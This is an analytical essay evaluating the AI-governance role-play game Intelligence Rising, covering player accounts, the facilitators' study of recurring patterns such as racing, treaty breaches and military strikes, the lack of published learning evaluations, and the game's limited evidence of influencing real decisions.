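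These accounts are specific and frank about mistakes, which makes them more useful than a satisfaction score. But they come from people who enjoyed the session enough to write about it at length and urge readers to play. The Alphabet player wrote a few days after the session and warned that some details might be wrong.

### What the players criticised

The American player's main complaint was that the rules don't let everyone win together, and they asked for a version that does. They had pursued a treaty because cooperation seemed "cool", though the game didn't reward it and they felt they should play to win to make it a good contest. They had also wavered between imitating a Kamala Harris administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. If players in other sessions do this too, their treaties are weak evidence of what governments would sign.

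Some of the drama came from confusion. The Alphabet player had wanted to pursue AGI in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and wrongly believed that one more research project would be enough. The facilitator thought Alphabet's open breach of the treaty made the session less realistic. China's player had played before, which they considered a little unfair to the others.

The facilitator's part in the military strike matters more for the wider evidence. The China player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator remarked, in a private call, that the rest of the world would condone military force. The player chose to attack, but might not have thought of it alone. The facilitator's summary also omits the private deal between Washington and Alphabet, which both sides describe in their own accounts. One person's account can therefore leave out how a crisis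 began, even a few days after a session.

Another player designed a home-made version of the game, the one with a team for the AI alignment community. It has five rounds of three years each. The organisers give every team secret goals, resources and weaknesses, and open each round with five to eight developments that follow from what the players did before. The designer had found the original "very entertaining" and hoped others would try it. Designing a new version takes engagement with the subject, but the designer doesn't describe learning anything in particular about AI from playing.

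CSER's page on the game and Technology Strategy Roleplay's annual report contain no client testimonials, which organisations that run workshops often publish. Testimonials would be weak evidence anyway, because the organisers would have chosen them.

### What the facilitators saw again and again

The facilitators' study covers far more play than any single player's account. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher each listed their own answers to questions about the sessions. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, then led them in grouping the answers into themes. Writing separately first was a sensible precaution, since the first person to speak in an open discussion can easily determine what the others talk about.

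For the 26 sessions without written documentation, the facilitators had to rely mostly on memory, in some cases of events up to four years earlier. People remember a simulated nuclear war better than successful but uneventful diplomacy, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of things that happen in the game than to how often they happen.

In the most familiar pattern, companies assure governments that safety comes first while neglecting it internally. Axios quotes the facilitators as saying that firms "often" do this and that a race between them "generally" develops. Calculating percentages would require a log of every session.

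Teams also steal AI secrets from each other, and the facilitators came to see cybersecurity as critical to how the race develops. Players tend to form blocs along national lines, with companies siding with their home governments. The usual teams encourage this, because they are the rival American and Chinese governments and one company from each country. A game with two American companies and a European one might produce different alliances.

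Players often negotiate international agreements, but these are fragile, and unexpected crises can abruptly change the course of a session. Cooperation usually requires governments to step in. In the Singapore Agreement, for example, governments led the negotiations and a company broke the deal. But the game's rules encourage this pattern, so it would be surprising if companies often cooperated successfully without governments.

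Players whose governments are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. According to Axios, the facilitators have become more concerned about this over time. It's unclear whether players attacked more often in later sessions or the facilitators just came to take the possibility more seriously.

A game may exaggerate this danger. A team about to lose in the last round has nothing left to protect, while a real president would have to live with the consequences of the war. But a real government might come to believe that a rival's AI would end its independence for good, which would put it in a position similar to the losing team's. The sessions illustrate this reasoning, but they can't show how likely a government is to follow it.

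The facilitators also concluded that AI could develop along widely different paths, and that misinformation and bias would cause trouble well before the most powerful systems arrived. Gruetzemacher told Axios that one of the biggest variables is who holds power in the United States. In the session that the players wrote up, the Republican senator Tom Cotton won the presidency after the treaty collapsed, and his government launched the nuclear attack. No player controlled the American electorate, so who wins a US election in the game probably depends a good deal on the facilitator.

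### What the study can't measure

All these findings describe players' behaviour in the game and three experienced facilitators' interpretations of it. They don't show what players learned, because a facilitator doesn't know what each person believed beforehand or still remembers a month later. Success in the game is a poor measure of learning. The American player who reported the strongest lesson had helped to wreck the treaty and lost, and the winner came away with advice on how to deceive people.

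The facilitators acknowledge several weaknesses in the study, including recruiting players from narrow circles and differences in their own rulings. They still believe the game has effectively exposed players to how complex and uncertain AI governance is. That may well be true, but it is the opinion of people who designed the game and ran it for years.

Avin (2024), one of the three facilitators, warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that the estimates experts give in a survey could all be flawed in the same way. The survey is then useful mainly as a record of what people currently believe. The same applies to the facilitators' shared view of the game.

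Avin compares various ways of exploring the future of AI and finds problems with each. Novels and films favour extremes because they have to entertain. Specialists who write books tend to see the future through their own discipline, and their predictions usually turn out badly. Wargames take considerable resources and expertise to run well, but people in opposing roles have to respond to each other, which can bring out strategies or chances for cooperation that nobody would have thought of alone. That benefit doesn't depend on the sessions being accurate forecasts.

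This is a good argument for using the game to generate ideas. A policy team that had never considered what to do if a company secretly broke an AI treaty could learn something from the Singapore Agreement, even if the story is improbable. Someone would then have to check the idea by other means, such as asking lawyers and weapons inspectors how a government could detect such a breach.

### Has anyone tested the players?

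The makers have collected the right sort of data. CSER describes surveys before and after play, observation during the game and assessments by the facilitator, and says a series of academic papers based on them will appear "shortly". Technology Strategy Roleplay also says it collects feedback through surveys and interviews. In June 2024 it acknowledged that it had not yet formally published what it had learned from impact evaluations going back to 2019.

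The charity was then preparing two papers. One, the facilitators' study, has since come out. The other, evidently the evaluation by Mani and colleagues, was to examine how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. It does not seem to have come out by December 2026, but it is the more important of the two for anyone deciding whether to pay for a session.

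The delay doesn't mean the results were bad. The rules have changed several times since 2019, groups are small, and busy people often ignore a second questionnaire. Technology Strategy Roleplay listed impact evaluation among its risks, and planned to bring in outside experts and publish in peer-reviewed journals. Even a plain table of the existing answers, with the number of people who didn't reply, would be much better than publishing nothing.

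The gap is common among educational games. For example, about half of 132 publications on natural hazard games report on whether the games were usable, but little is known about how well the games work.

Other designers have run at least a basic test of what their players learn. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a one-hour online game about how AI systems generate images. Thirty people, 13 of them self-described novices, played in groups of three and answered seven open questions before and after the game. The researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding, so they could see whether a player had corrected a mistake or picked up a new one. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

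Players' ratings of a session don't show whether it changed their attitudes. In the security game *TASEP* (2023), players role-play social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access or information. They rated the game 4.66 out of 5 as an introduction to the subject, but their attitudes towards such attacks did not change. The designers thought that changing attitudes would take all the game's scenarios, played over several days or weeks. If they are right, TSR's experiment with spreading one game over three meetings and a seminar may be more promising than its usual single afternoon.

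The game closest in subject to Intelligence Rising is Age of Intelligence, in which nations and technology companies negotiate the future of AI. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) ran a three-hour session with thirty students and staff in December 2024. HvA researchers also collected 28 questionnaires during the project, asking players what they had experienced and which parts of the game had helped them learn. The answers could help designers improve the game, but people are not always good judges of how much they have learned.

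### What a convincing test would need

A good test of Intelligence Rising would compare players with similar people who spent the same time on a lecture and discussion about AI governance. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the game or the lecture, and let the lecture group play later. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the role-play or from four hours of thinking about AI.

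The questions should test reasoning as well as concern. Players could read a new scenario, such as a company hiding a dangerous result from its regulator, and explain what they would do and what might go wrong. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which group had written each one. A follow-up six months later would show what people remembered and whether they had done anything differently at work.

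A small charity could run such a test. Researchers need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) at the usual level of significance. They need more if people in the same session influence each other. With ten people per session and 5% of the variation in scores due to differences between sessions, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 93 in each group. That requires nine or ten game sessions and as many lectures. At the pace of the 43 sessions, the games would take less than a year.

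The researchers could run an easier check using the dice. An attempt to cheat on a treaty might succeed in some sessions while an identical attempt fails in others, purely because of the roll. Afterwards, the researchers could ask all the players how likely a real AI treaty is to hold. If the answers depended heavily on the roll, players would be treating a chance event as evidence about the world, and facilitators would need to spend more of the debrief warning them against it.

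### Has it changed any decisions?

From the start, the makers wanted the game to affect what organisations do. Avin and colleagues hoped it would help people reflect on "strategic mistakes that can be avoided today". Technology Strategy Roleplay wants better decisions and more accountability from the people who make them, and hopes to pass on lessons from influential players to AI governance specialists.

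The facilitators' study partly meets the last of these aims, because other researchers can now read and dispute its findings. However, most of the players it covers were not the influential people TSR had in mind.

There is much less evidence that the game has influenced decisions. Neither CSER nor Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR) names a law, a national strategy or an official report that drew on the game, or an AI company that changed its safety policy after playing. TSR's 2024 report lists milestones as small as hiring three short-term contractors for game materials and branding, so it would very likely have included an example of such influence unless the client wanted secrecy. Officials may still have used something they learned without crediting the game, or may have done so after the report appeared.

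Google DeepMind modeled Science 2030 on Intelligence Rising, so the game has influenced how a leading AI developer explores the future of science. There is no sign that the game has affected how the company builds or releases AI.

The game has also influenced how journalists describe the AI race. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. This overstates what the sessions show, because a game with a race built into its rules can illustrate that alarm but hardly confirm it.

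In March 2025, when reaching the Trump administration was still a hope, Gruetzemacher told Axios that things were "really not looking good at the moment" for responsible AI development, but that governments sometimes accept safety measures as part of national security. Gruetzemacher said Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute might be a sign of this.

A session might persuade American officials of the need for coordination, as Gruetzemacher hoped. But an official who played through the Singapore Agreement, with its missing clause and secret Chinese build-up, might well conclude that the United States should never sign an AI treaty with China.
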